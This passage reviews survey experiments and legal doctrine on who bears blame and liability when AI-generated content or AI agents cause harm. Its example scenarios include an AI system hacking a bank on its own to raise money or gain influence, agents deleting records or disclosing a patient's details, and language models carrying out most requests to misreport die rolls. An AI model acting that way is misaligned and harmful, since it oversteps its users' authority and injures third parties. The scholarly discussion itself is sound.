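Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested the asymmetry thesis more directly. Three of them had co-written the article that proposed it. In mid-2023 they surveyed people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore, and kept the answers of 1,802. Each participant read about Robin, who either writes a blog post by hand with information from the internet, produces it with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or produces it with a personalised model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. Robin quickly skims the post and publishes it, and it turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

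The experiment tests the act of adopting an output. In every version, Robin is as careless as the clinic manager who skimmed her leaflet, and the story mentions no harmful instruction. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those for the handwritten post, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
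|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Using a standard model reduced Robin's credit in all three countries but did not significantly reduce Robin's blame in any of them. This is roughly what the asymmetry thesis predicts, and it suggests that participants did not accept "the system wrote it" as an excuse. Robin was not blamed significantly more for writing and publishing the false sentences than for publishing false sentences the model had written. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

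The British result goes further than the thesis that the standard for blame stays the same. Perhaps British participants thought that trusting a chatbot was itself careless, but the researchers did not test this. The American increase of 5.5 points would have been significant if the researchers had not corrected for multiple comparisons, so it is too early to conclude that AI makes no difference to blame in the United States.

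In every group, participants gave Robin more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one. Earp and colleagues warn against relying on this gap as support for the asymmetry thesis, because they collected credit and blame on separate scales, and 60 points of credit may not equal 60 points of blame. The gap also appeared when Robin used no AI, so AI cannot be its only cause. Better evidence for the thesis is that using AI lowered one rating without lowering the other.

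The samples also have weaknesses. The researchers excluded 30% of the British participants and 28% of the Americans, mostly for failing a comprehension question about the story, but only about 10% of the Chinese participants. Differences between the countries may therefore partly reflect who remained. In Singapore, a programming error showed the no-AI groups information about language models before they gave their ratings. The researchers discarded those groups, so the Singapore data can only be used to compare the two kinds of model. They also had not registered a prediction in advance about the comparison with the no-AI version, which matters most for the asymmetry thesis.

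The researchers had predicted that a personalised model would earn Robin more credit than a standard one. It did, by 14.3 points in Britain and 17.6 in both the United States and Singapore, but the 5.1-point difference in China was not significant. Robin did no extra work on this post, so participants seem to have given credit for the earlier writing used to train the model. That fits Maslen and colleagues' view that talent deserves credit largely because of the training behind it. If the clinic had trained a system on leaflets the manager once wrote, people might credit her for a new leaflet that took her five minutes. It is less clear whether they would be rewarding her past effort or the originality of her writing. Some participants explained their low ratings for the standard model by Robin's lack of effort and others by a lack of creativity, but the researchers did not formally analyse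 these comments.

The experiment also doesn't include a human assistant. Robin either writes the post or uses AI, so the loss of credit may come from delegating the writing to anyone. Hong and colleagues propose a test that would settle this. The same person would approve a text drafted by either a human or an AI system, and participants would rate credit and blame on comparable scales. Hong and colleagues predict that replacing the human with AI would reduce credit more than blame, but they treat this asymmetry as a conceptual argument and not yet an established effect.

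### Ordering a crime or asking only for money

Carro and Lagnado varied the instruction instead. In their story, a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after an exchange with a user named Henry, who wants money for a political campaign. In one version, Henry orders the system to raise the money by hacking the bank. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it decides on its own to hack the bank. In a third, he only mentions his plans, and the system decides to get money to increase its own influence. About 160 people from Britain and the United States each read one version and rated Henry and the AI separately, from 0 to 100. A later study added the system's developer. The table gives the average blame.

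| Version of the story | Henry | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hack | 86.7 | 47.4 | – |
| Henry asks only for money | 49.7 | 73.7 | – |
| Henry only mentions his plans | 49.4 | 73.2 | – |
| Henry orders the hack, and the developer ignored a warning from its own tests | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Henry asks only for money, and the developer tested too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

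Participants blamed Henry far more when he chose the criminal method. This fits the view that an instruction can be wrong in itself, however little the user controls the details. But the size of the difference, 37 points, is unreliable. Henry is described as "a malicious user" in the version where he orders the hack and as "a user" in the version where he asks for money, so some of the difference may be a response to that label.

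Surprisingly, Henry received as much blame for mentioning his plans as for asking for money. He requested nothing in that version, and on most philosophical accounts he would deserve no blame. His average rating was near 50, but the ratings varied widely (the standard deviation was 35 points), so many participants must have blamed him much more or much less than that.

In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI ordered the hack and Henry carried it out. Henry received about 87 points of blame, almost exactly what he had received for ordering the AI to do it. Participants thus judged directing a machine to commit a crime about as harshly as committing it on a machine's orders, in line with the doctrine of innocent agency. The AI received only 57 points for giving the order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse and an AI system as less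 free to do so.

When the AI asked Henry only for money and he chose to hack the bank, he received about 94 points and the AI about 26. When Henry made the same vague request, he received almost twice as many points as the AI did for making it. Participants may have thought a person should know better than to give a powerful system such an open-ended goal, or they may have been reluctant to blame a machine for asking, but the study cannot separate these explanations.

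### Adding a developer, or splitting the AI in two

The developer's failings barely affected how much people blamed Henry when he ordered the hack. But his blame fell from 49.7 to 36.4 when he asked only for money, even though that version added that he had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. This comparison is less reliable than one within a single study because it uses people recruited for different studies.

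One could defend the participants' leniency on the grounds that someone who uses a widely sold product may reasonably assume its maker has tested it. The developer's failure to do so would then give Henry a partial excuse.

A further study makes that defence less convincing. Carro and Lagnado kept the vague request but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame fell to 28.2, although nobody in the story behaved differently. Participants rated everyone on separate scales, so they did not have to blame Henry less when there was something else to blame, but they seem to have done so anyway. The number of components in the software surely does not affect how much blame a user deserves.

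Participants blamed the developer more than Henry or the AI when Henry had asked only for money. This is some evidence against the idea that people always blame the nearest human, the pattern Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But participants had read exactly what the developer had failed to do. People who read about a real accident may know the user's name but nothing about the company's testing.

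### Where the blame goes when the AI cannot bear it

Court verdicts cannot show how much blame people want to put on an AI system, because it cannot be a party to a lawsuit. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented accidents and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that developed and deployed the system, and the system itself. The researchers then told the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

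The user does something different in each accident:

- A restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password to a server he shares with a neighbour and asks it to fix his slow website. It deletes the neighbour's business records. This tests letting a system act unsupervised, and is the closest of the four to the clinic's booking agent.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to get feedback. The system learns from the file and later gives long excerpts to strangers, who post them online.
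- A fan uses AI and other software to make fake recordings of an influencer crying for help and shares them on a forum. A scammer plays one to her husband.
- A man passes on an AI-generated diet plan to a friend and adds his own advice to fast. The friend, who has kidney disease, ignores the plan's warning to see a doctor.

Of the 190 jurors who passed a check on both accidents, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Altogether, the AI received some fault in 97 of 389 judgments (about 25%).

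Nguyen and colleagues used two measures to find out where the AI's share went. One juror's figures for the leaked novel illustrate both. The juror first gave the author 10%, the company 40%, the editor 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI excluded, the juror gave the author 12%, the company 47% and the editor 41%.

One measure assumes that the company should take over all of the AI's fault. The company would have had 55%, but this juror gave it only 47%. The other 8 points went to the author and the editor, so by this measure some of the AI's blame shifted to the victim and the user. Blame shifted to one or both of them in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%).

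Under the other measure, everyone's share should grow in proportion. Without the AI's 15 points, 85 remain, so the company's 40 points become 47%, the author's share becomes 12% and the editor's becomes 41%. These figures match the juror's answers, so no blame leaked by this measure. Across the experiment, it leaked in only 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. The researchers left out two judgments in which the AI received all the fault, because there was nothing to scale up. Another juror started from the same four figures and ended with 25% for the author, 30% for the company and 45% for the editor, which counts as a leak on both measures.

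The 27% figure is better evidence that people shift an AI system's blame onto users and victims. The 73% figure depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its system does. Nobody had told the jurors to follow that rule, though it may be a good one, and a juror who kept everyone's relative fault the same was not treating the user unfairly. Of the 26 judgments that shifted blame on the stricter measure, 13 shifted it to the user alone, 10 to the victim alone and 3 to both. The user's relative share rose in about one in six of the judgments that had blamed the AI. Some of these jurors may just have changed their minds, which the experiment could not rule out because it had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still included.

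The jurors were also not typical of the public. They all had university degrees and had passed a demanding test on the meaning of legal fault, which 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up on. They heard no witnesses and did not discuss the case with other jurors. They divided fault under a simplified version of legal negligence, so their answers may not match the moral blame they would have assigned. But they rarely moved a share of fault across a legal threshold after learning how the rules for dividing damages would convert fault into money.

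Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between how much fault jurors assigned to the AI and how far they thought the systems they used in daily life could plan or feel (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11). Epstein and colleagues had found a clearer link between seeing an AI system as having a mind and blaming it, but they asked participants about the system in the story itself. How a story portrays a system may affect blame more than people's general beliefs about AI do.

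### How vague instructions affect users' own honesty

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what users do instead of how others judge them. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. The way they instructed the program made a large difference:

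| Type of instruction | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated what the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose examples for the program to learn from, either honest or dishonest | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

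The results were almost the same in a second study, in which participants could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues explain the results by how morally uncomfortable it is to cheat in each case. A person who writes the rule "if the die shows one, report six" has to spell out the lie, while a person who turns a dial towards profit can leave it to the machine. The researchers arrived at the 15% figure by counting any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, which is a strict definition. The stakes were also small, at most 60 cents.

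When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, as most users of AI systems do, about 25% said they had asked for some cheating. That is close to the figure for explicit rules and far below the figure for the dial. They showed no clear tendency to ask machines for more cheating than they asked of human helpers. In a similar experiment on tax, participants wanted machines to declare 83% of their income and humans to declare 85%. So the type of instruction seems to affect users' honesty more than whether a machine or a human receives it.

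Human helpers carried out roughly 25–40% of the requests for full cheating across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models complied with about 95% of such requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates may not describe current systems. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. If a system is less likely than a person to refuse a bad instruction, the instruction is more likely to lead to harm, and the user has more reason to think before giving it.

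These results make the leniency towards Henry's vague request look risky. Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed him much less when he left the method to the AI, and Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated most when they could leave the method to a machine. Someone who wants a dishonest result therefore has a reason to ask for it vaguely. Henry may not have imagined a bank robbery, but a participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" could work out that the only way to earn more was to misreport the rolls. Suppose the clinic manager tells an agent to bring down the number of recorded missed appointments before an inspection. The harmless wording of her request doesn't excuse her if she expects the agent to alter the records.

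The interface's designer may also deserve some of the blame. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for users to claim they did not know how the machine would interpret their instructions. They also recommend always giving people the option to do the task themselves. In the two language-model studies, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do it themselves in future.

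### What these judgments can show about deserved blame

The experiments are good evidence of what users can expect from other people. A user who publishes AI text will probably receive less credit if readers know about the AI, but may not receive less blame. Earp and colleagues point out that this gives people an incentive to hide their use of AI. The experiments can also test factual claims in philosophical arguments. In his argument about retribution gaps, for example, Danaher assumes that people who suffer harm look for a culprit, and participants did readily blame users, developers and even the AI itself.

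Carro and Lagnado found that people still held humans responsible for what an autonomous system did. They say this runs counter to the responsibility gap, but the argument for the gap concerns who deserves blame, not whom people blame. A high blame rating therefore cannot show that no gap exists.

Popular judgments can be wrong. If people blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided, they are ignoring the control condition on responsibility, and we should not give up that condition just because many people ignore it. Hong and colleagues also distinguish observers' judgments of responsibility from whether that responsibility is justified. Still, philosophers rely on judgments about invented cases too, so participants' ratings have some bearing on what users deserve. The ratings should count for more when participants are responding to something that plausibly matters,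 such as who chose the criminal method, than when they are responding to the number of components in the AI. Surveys cannot establish which factors matter, because that requires an argument about responsibility.

The experiments also leave some of the most useful questions unanswered. Earp and colleagues asked participants only about credit when Robin's post was helpful and only about blame when it was harmful. Robin was equally careless in both cases, so anyone who thinks people deserve blame for taking a risk should blame Robin for the helpful post too. No version had Robin check the post thoroughly and still miss an error, so the study cannot show whether people would excuse a careful user.

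## Who should pay: negligence, vicarious liability and strict liability

Psychologists can leave open whether a careful user deserves blame, but a court hearing an injured patient's claim has to decide who bears the cost. The patient bears it if nobody else is made to pay. The court can therefore order someone to pay without deciding that they behaved badly.

In 1905 the crew of a steamship kept it tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a violent storm, and the waves threw it against the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the state's supreme court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. Ordinary damages like these only move a loss from one party to another, whereas punitive damages, such as the $200 million award against Tesla, also express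 blame.

Three legal rules could make someone pay for harm done through AI, and they treat users, deployers and developers differently:

| Rule | User | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Pays for careless instructions, checks or supervision | Pays for a careless choice of system, settings or staffing | Pays for careless design, testing or warnings |
| Vicarious liability | Pays only if a court treats the user as the system's employer | Pays for its employees' negligence, and perhaps for the system's errors | Pays for its own employees' negligence |
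| Strict product liability | Normally pays nothing | Normally pays nothing, unless it sells or rebrands the system | Pays if a defect in the system caused the harm |

### Negligence

A negligence claim in the United States generally has five parts, which Nguyen and colleagues list as duty, breach, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages. The patient who took the wrong dose could probably prove all five against the clinic manager. She owed care to her leaflet's readers, and a careful publisher of medical advice would have had the doses checked. The patient would not have taken the overdose without the leaflet, the risk of overdose is what makes unchecked doses dangerous, and the patient fell ill.

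The rule applies to private users too. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) summarises existing state law, under which everyone is responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill". Someone who emails a neighbour an AI-written dosing chart falls under the same rule as a hospital, although a court would expect more medical knowledge from the hospital.

Even negligence law can make people pay when they do not deserve blame, because courts judge conduct by what a reasonable person would have done, not by the defendant's own abilities. In the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack that caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had used his best judgement and should not suffer for lacking the highest intelligence, but he lost. Philosophers still disagree about whether people deserve blame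 for risks they never noticed, but courts have long been able to make them pay compensation for the resulting harm.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for deciding how much care is enough. Skipping a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a clinic can pay a pharmacist $20 to check a leaflet, and an unchecked leaflet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100,000 injury. The expected loss is $100, so skipping the check is negligent. If a better system cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss falls to $10, and the clinic can skip the check without being negligent. Patients injured by the remaining errors would then bear their own losses, unless another rule helps them.

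The law professor Andrew Selbst argued in 2020 that negligence fits AI users badly, partly because they often cannot foresee how an opaque system will fail. He worries that the people they harm may then go without compensation. His argument is fairly weak in the leaflet case, because courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and anyone can foresee that a wrong dose might make somebody ill. The argument is stronger when an agent chooses its own methods, because a user who asked for fewer missed appointments may have had no reason to think about emergency contacts.

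### The AI system as an employee

An employer is liable for negligence that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If the manager was careless, the patient can therefore sue the clinic, which has more money than the manager and probably has insurance. The patient could sue the manager as well but would seldom gain by it. In this way, existing law already protects many people who use AI at work.

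Negligence law does not help if everyone at the clinic was careful and only the system went wrong. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) lists several legal scholars who have compared AI systems with human agents. Among them is Anat Lior, who argued in 2020 that people who put AI systems to work should be liable for them as employers are for their staff. Huberman's similar theory places liability on deployers.

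A clinic that hires an assistant to write leaflets pays for the assistant's negligence. If it could stop paying by replacing the assistant with an AI system, it would have a financial incentive to do so even if the system made more mistakes. Treating the system like an employee would remove that incentive. Nguyen and colleagues add that an employer cannot escape liability by pointing to its employee's independent decision, so a company should not be able to escape it by pointing to its system's autonomy.

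Treating the system as an employee would also affect how a court divides fault. American courts generally add an employee's whole share to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The combined 64% put the employer over the 60% threshold at which Pennsylvania law let the victim collect all the damages from the employer. If a jury could assign fault to an AI system, the same rule would keep that share from falling on the user or the victim, as it sometimes did among the mock jurors.

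One remaining objection to the employee comparison is that an AI system commits no wrong for which an employer could be liable. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin answered in 2024 that the law can judge AI by objective standards, which do not depend on intentions. A court could ask whether a human assistant who printed this dose would have been negligent. An assistant who had the correct table at hand and wrote "two tablets" instead of one probably would have been, so the clinic would pay. This solves the legal problem, but it makes the employee comparison less important, because the clinic would in effect be strictly liable whenever its system performed worse than a careful person.

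It is also unclear who the employer would be. The clinic assigns the work, but the developer trained the system and can change how it behaves overnight. Businesses are generally not liable for the negligence of independent contractors, so if the system is more like an outside translation bureau than a member of staff, the clinic would be liable only for choosing it carelessly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal refused to treat an airline's chatbot as separate from the airline, but it is easier to hold a company responsible for a chatbot on its own website than to hold a private person responsible for an agent rented by the month.

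Employers are not liable for everything an employee does. A delivery driver who takes a long detour to visit a friend may be acting outside the job, and the employer may then not be liable for a crash. The clinic's agent emailed the patient's brother to reduce missed appointments, as it had been assigned to do, so the clinic would struggle to argue that the email was outside the agent's job.

### Products, animals and explosives

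The classic defence of strict product liability comes from *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of California's supreme court argued in a separate opinion that the manufacturer should pay even without negligence, because it could insure the risk and have the cost "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business". In 2014, David Vladeck argued that the makers of driverless cars should be strictly liable, so that an injured person would not have to identify the human error behind a machine's unexplained failure.

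Product liability is less strict than some other forms of strict liability. Under some national rules on dangerous activities, a victim usually has to prove only that the risk materialised (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023). Under product liability, the victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. In many American states, proving a design defect requires showing that a safer design was reasonable, which is close to proving negligence. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no US jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule specifically for AI products, although victims can use the general rule, as the plaintiffs did against Tesla.

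Product rules concern the developer, while the comparison with animals treats the user or deployer as an owner. At common law, the keeper of a tiger pays for the harm it does even if the cage was sound. A dog owner who was not negligent traditionally pays only if they knew the dog was dangerous, though many American states have made dog owners strictly liable for bites. Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed in 2009 that the law treat robots like domestic animals. On that model, the clinic would be strictly liable for its agent's disclosures only once it knew that the agent tended to misuse records.

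The dog rule seems about right for an agent whose owner has watched it for months. It works less well when the developer replaces the underlying model, because the agent's behavior can then change overnight in a way that a dog's temperament does not.

People who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, are also strictly liable. American courts often ask whether the activity creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that training and deploying some advanced AI systems should count as abnormally dangerous. That argument may succeed for a system that could help cause a catastrophe, but it would not cover ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that almost half of American adults had used AI chatbots by June 2026, so asking one for a leaflet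 is not uncommon.

### The case for paying without fault

In 1980, Steven Shavell set out the economic argument that best separates strict liability from negligence, which concerns how often people do something risky. With the better system, the expected loss is $10 per leaflet and a check costs $20. Suppose each leaflet is worth $8 to the clinic and nothing to patients, who can read the same instructions on the packet. Under negligence, the clinic pays nothing for injuries because skipping the check is reasonable, so it keeps publishing, and society loses $2 on every leaflet. Under strict liability, the clinic still has no reason to buy the check, but it has a reason to stop publishing because the $10 it would expect to pay for injuries exceeds the $8 it gains.

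Strict liability can also encourage improvements that a court would not think to require. A judge can tell whether a clinic skipped an obvious check, but can rarely tell whether a developer should have trained its model differently. If the developer pays for every injury that a defect causes, it has a financial reason to work this out itself. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident costs should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That is likely to be the developer when the fault is in a model that thousands of clinics use, and more likely to be the clinic when the harm comes from its decision to give an agent every patient's contact details.

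Traynor's argument was about insurance. If 10,000 clinics use the leaflet system and its defects cost ten patients a year $100,000 each, the developer can cover the whole loss by charging each clinic an extra $100 a year. A patient who loses $100,000 may be ruined. Insurance works less well if one faulty update causes the same error at every clinic on the same day, because an insurer relies on few of its customers having accidents at the same time.

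Proof may matter most to victims. A patient who has to prove negligence may need to know what the developer's tests revealed, which settings the clinic chose and why the system confused two tablet strengths, and the defendants hold nearly all of that information. Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but in a product case still has to prove a defect.

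### Useful systems and ordinary users

Strict liability does harm if one number in Shavell's argument changes. If patients gain $5 from each leaflet because the packet's print is too small to read, each leaflet produces $13 of benefit for $10 of expected loss. A clinic that receives $8 and pays $10 will still stop publishing, and patients will lose a worthwhile leaflet. Ryan Abbott argued in 2018 that where automation is safer than people, its suppliers should face negligence instead of strict liability, so that the law does not slow the adoption of technology that prevents injuries.

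Evidence that liability discourages the use of AI is thin. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022) reports a 2020 survey in which 43% of European companies that planned to adopt AI, but had not yet done so, named liability as the most relevant external obstacle. The European Commission cited this figure in support of new liability rules. But these companies may worry as much about unclear rules as about having to pay, so the survey does not show that strict liability would make them abandon their plans.

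The objection is more serious for private users. A developer can raise its prices and a clinic can buy insurance, but a person who asks an agent to plan a neighbour's party can't easily do either. Krook has proposed strict criminal liability for users where an agent's risks are common knowledge. This would be harsher still, because it would punish people. If a risk is common knowledge, someone who ignores it can already be negligent or reckless. Strict liability would mainly extend criminal liability to users who knew of the risk and took proper precautions, and the criminal law should not punish them.

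The computer scientist Mark Burgess favours placing responsibility near the user for a different reason, which is that whoever receives a service is free to refuse it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) therefore argues that the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent and the end user has final responsibility for using it at all. On this account, terms of use can also transfer responsibility for safe use to the user. This argument might settle a dispute between a developer and a large company that negotiated its contract, but it has little force against a patient who accepted no terms and may not have known that AI wrote the leaflet.

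### Dividing a loss of $100,000

Suppose a freelance bookkeeper tells an AI agent to tidy up a client's accounts. The agent deletes the records, and the client loses $100,000. A jury assigns 35% of the fault to the bookkeeper for giving the agent permission to delete files, 55% to the software company that deployed the agent for removing a confirmation step, and 10% to the client for ignoring reminders to make a backup.

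Most American states would first deduct the client's share, which leaves $90,000. In the few that keep contributory negligence, a client even slightly at fault would receive nothing.

Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the bookkeeper owes $35,000 and the company owes $55,000. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the full $90,000 from either of them. If the company pays it all, it can claim $35,000 from the bookkeeper. When both can pay, the two rules lead to the same final division, and joint liability mainly saves the client from pursuing two defendants.

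The rules come apart when one defendant has no money. Some states compromise by making a defendant jointly liable only if it bears most of the fault. Others divide the share that cannot be collected among everyone else who was at fault, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. The table shows what the client would receive:

| Rule | Both defendants can pay | The bookkeeper has no money | The company has no money |
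|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $90,000 | $55,000 from the company | $35,000 from the bookkeeper |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 from the company | $90,000 from the bookkeeper |
| Joint liability only above 50% of the fault | $90,000 | $90,000 from the company | $35,000 from the bookkeeper |
| Uncollectible share divided by fault | $90,000 | $84,615 from the company | $77,778 from the bookkeeper |

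The last row drops the insolvent party and scales the remaining shares up to total 100%. Without the bookkeeper, 55 + 10 = 65 points of fault remain, and the company's share is 55/65, or about 84.6%. Without the company, 35 + 10 = 45 points remain, and the bookkeeper's share is 35/45, or about 77.8%.

Joint liability protects victims, but it can be hard on users. If a start-up fails after its agent goes wrong, the bookkeeper may owe $90,000 despite bearing a minority of the fault. In principle, a defendant with 1% of the fault can owe nearly all the damages. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, which would protect victims even when jurors shift an AI system's blame onto the wrong people. For private users, a better rule seems to be joint liability only for defendants with more than 50% of the fault. The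 bookkeeper would then never have to pay the company's share, though the company would still owe the full amount if the bookkeeper could not pay.

The bookkeeper was self-employed, but if he or she had been the company's employee, the company would have been liable for both of their shares, which made up 90% of the fault. The client would then have had little reason to ask how much the bookkeeper could pay.

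### The European Union's product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985 and makes clear that software, including software used over the internet, is a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. The old directive still governs earlier products.

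Manufacturers, including AI developers, may have to pay, as may importers, distributors and online platforms in some circumstances, but ordinary users do not. A clinic could count as a manufacturer if it put its own name on a chatbot and presented it as its own product, or if it substantially modified a system and then supplied it to others. People who share free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt.

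Several provisions of the EU directive address problems that philosophers raised about learning machines. According to its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration. A developer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove that defence for some products.

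The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. Once a victim has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer fails to comply, the court must presume a defect. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that whichever is to be presumed is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

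If a third party's carelessness contributed to the harm, the developer still owes the victim full compensation. The manager's skimming would therefore not reduce what the developer owed the patient, though national law might let the developer recover some of the money from the clinic. But the injured person's own carelessness can reduce the award. This is the main way the directive could count against a private user, who might receive less for an injury caused by an AI system they used carelessly.

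The directive does not cover many of the harms people fear from AI. Individuals can claim under it for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless they use it only for work, and damage to data unless they use it for work at all. The bookkeeper's client could not claim for damage to business records. If an email written by an agent revealed a patient's diagnosis, the patient could not claim for the loss of privacy itself, but might have a claim under data protection law.

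The leaflet is a harder case because, under the recitals, information is not a product. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, a newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the printed newspaper was not a defective product. A developer might argue that a wrong dose is also only bad information. The patient's best answer would be that the software is the product, and that a system sold for writing dosage leaflets is unsafe if it misreads a dosing table.

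### The directive that would have covered users

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that somebody had been at fault. European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) says that it covered fault by "providers, developers, users". It would have left each country's definition of fault in place but made causation easier to prove. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* (2022), a court would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output if three conditions held:

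1. The defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
3. The output had led to the damage.

A professional user's failure to follow a high-risk system's instructions or monitor it properly could satisfy the first condition. Under the proposal, the presumption would have applied to people using AI privately only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so. This limit was sensible because it spared people who merely typed a request but still covered those who disabled a safeguard.

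Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the withdrawal official that October. A European who wants to sue a careless user must therefore rely on national law, without the help in proving causation that the proposal would have provided.

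### California and Colorado

California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It covers more people than the European directive but imposes less on them. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. The wording doesn't limit this to businesses, so the law covers a private user whose agent damages someone else's files. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law mainly as a response to chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm.

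The law bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it creates no new duty to pay. A claimant still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability, and the defendant can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The law's position is close to that of Königs, who held that a machine's independence does not excuse anyone's carelessness. The ban may make little practical difference, however, because defendants may instead argue that they could not have foreseen what the agent would do.

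The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is narrower. It replaces the state's earlier AI act and covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May. If someone sues over unlawful discrimination in such a decision, the court must divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

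Suppose the clinic uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, and the tool illegally marks down older ones. The developer may have to pay a share if it marketed the tool for hiring, but it owes nothing under this rule if the tool was a general chatbot that it never intended or advertised for that use. The act also voids contract terms that would make one party cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts, so a large developer cannot use its standard terms to pass its share to a small clinic.

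The Colorado rule does not apply to the dosage leaflet or the bookkeeper's lost files, because neither involves discrimination. The act also excludes routine scheduling. It does not cover purely private users, because a deployer must be doing business in Colorado, though someone who uses AI to screen tenants before renting out a flat might qualify as a deployer.

### Proposals in the United States and Britain

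The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create federal product liability rules for AI. Developers could be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*, which listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, Durbin makes the deterrence argument that letting victims sue will force companies to design for safety.

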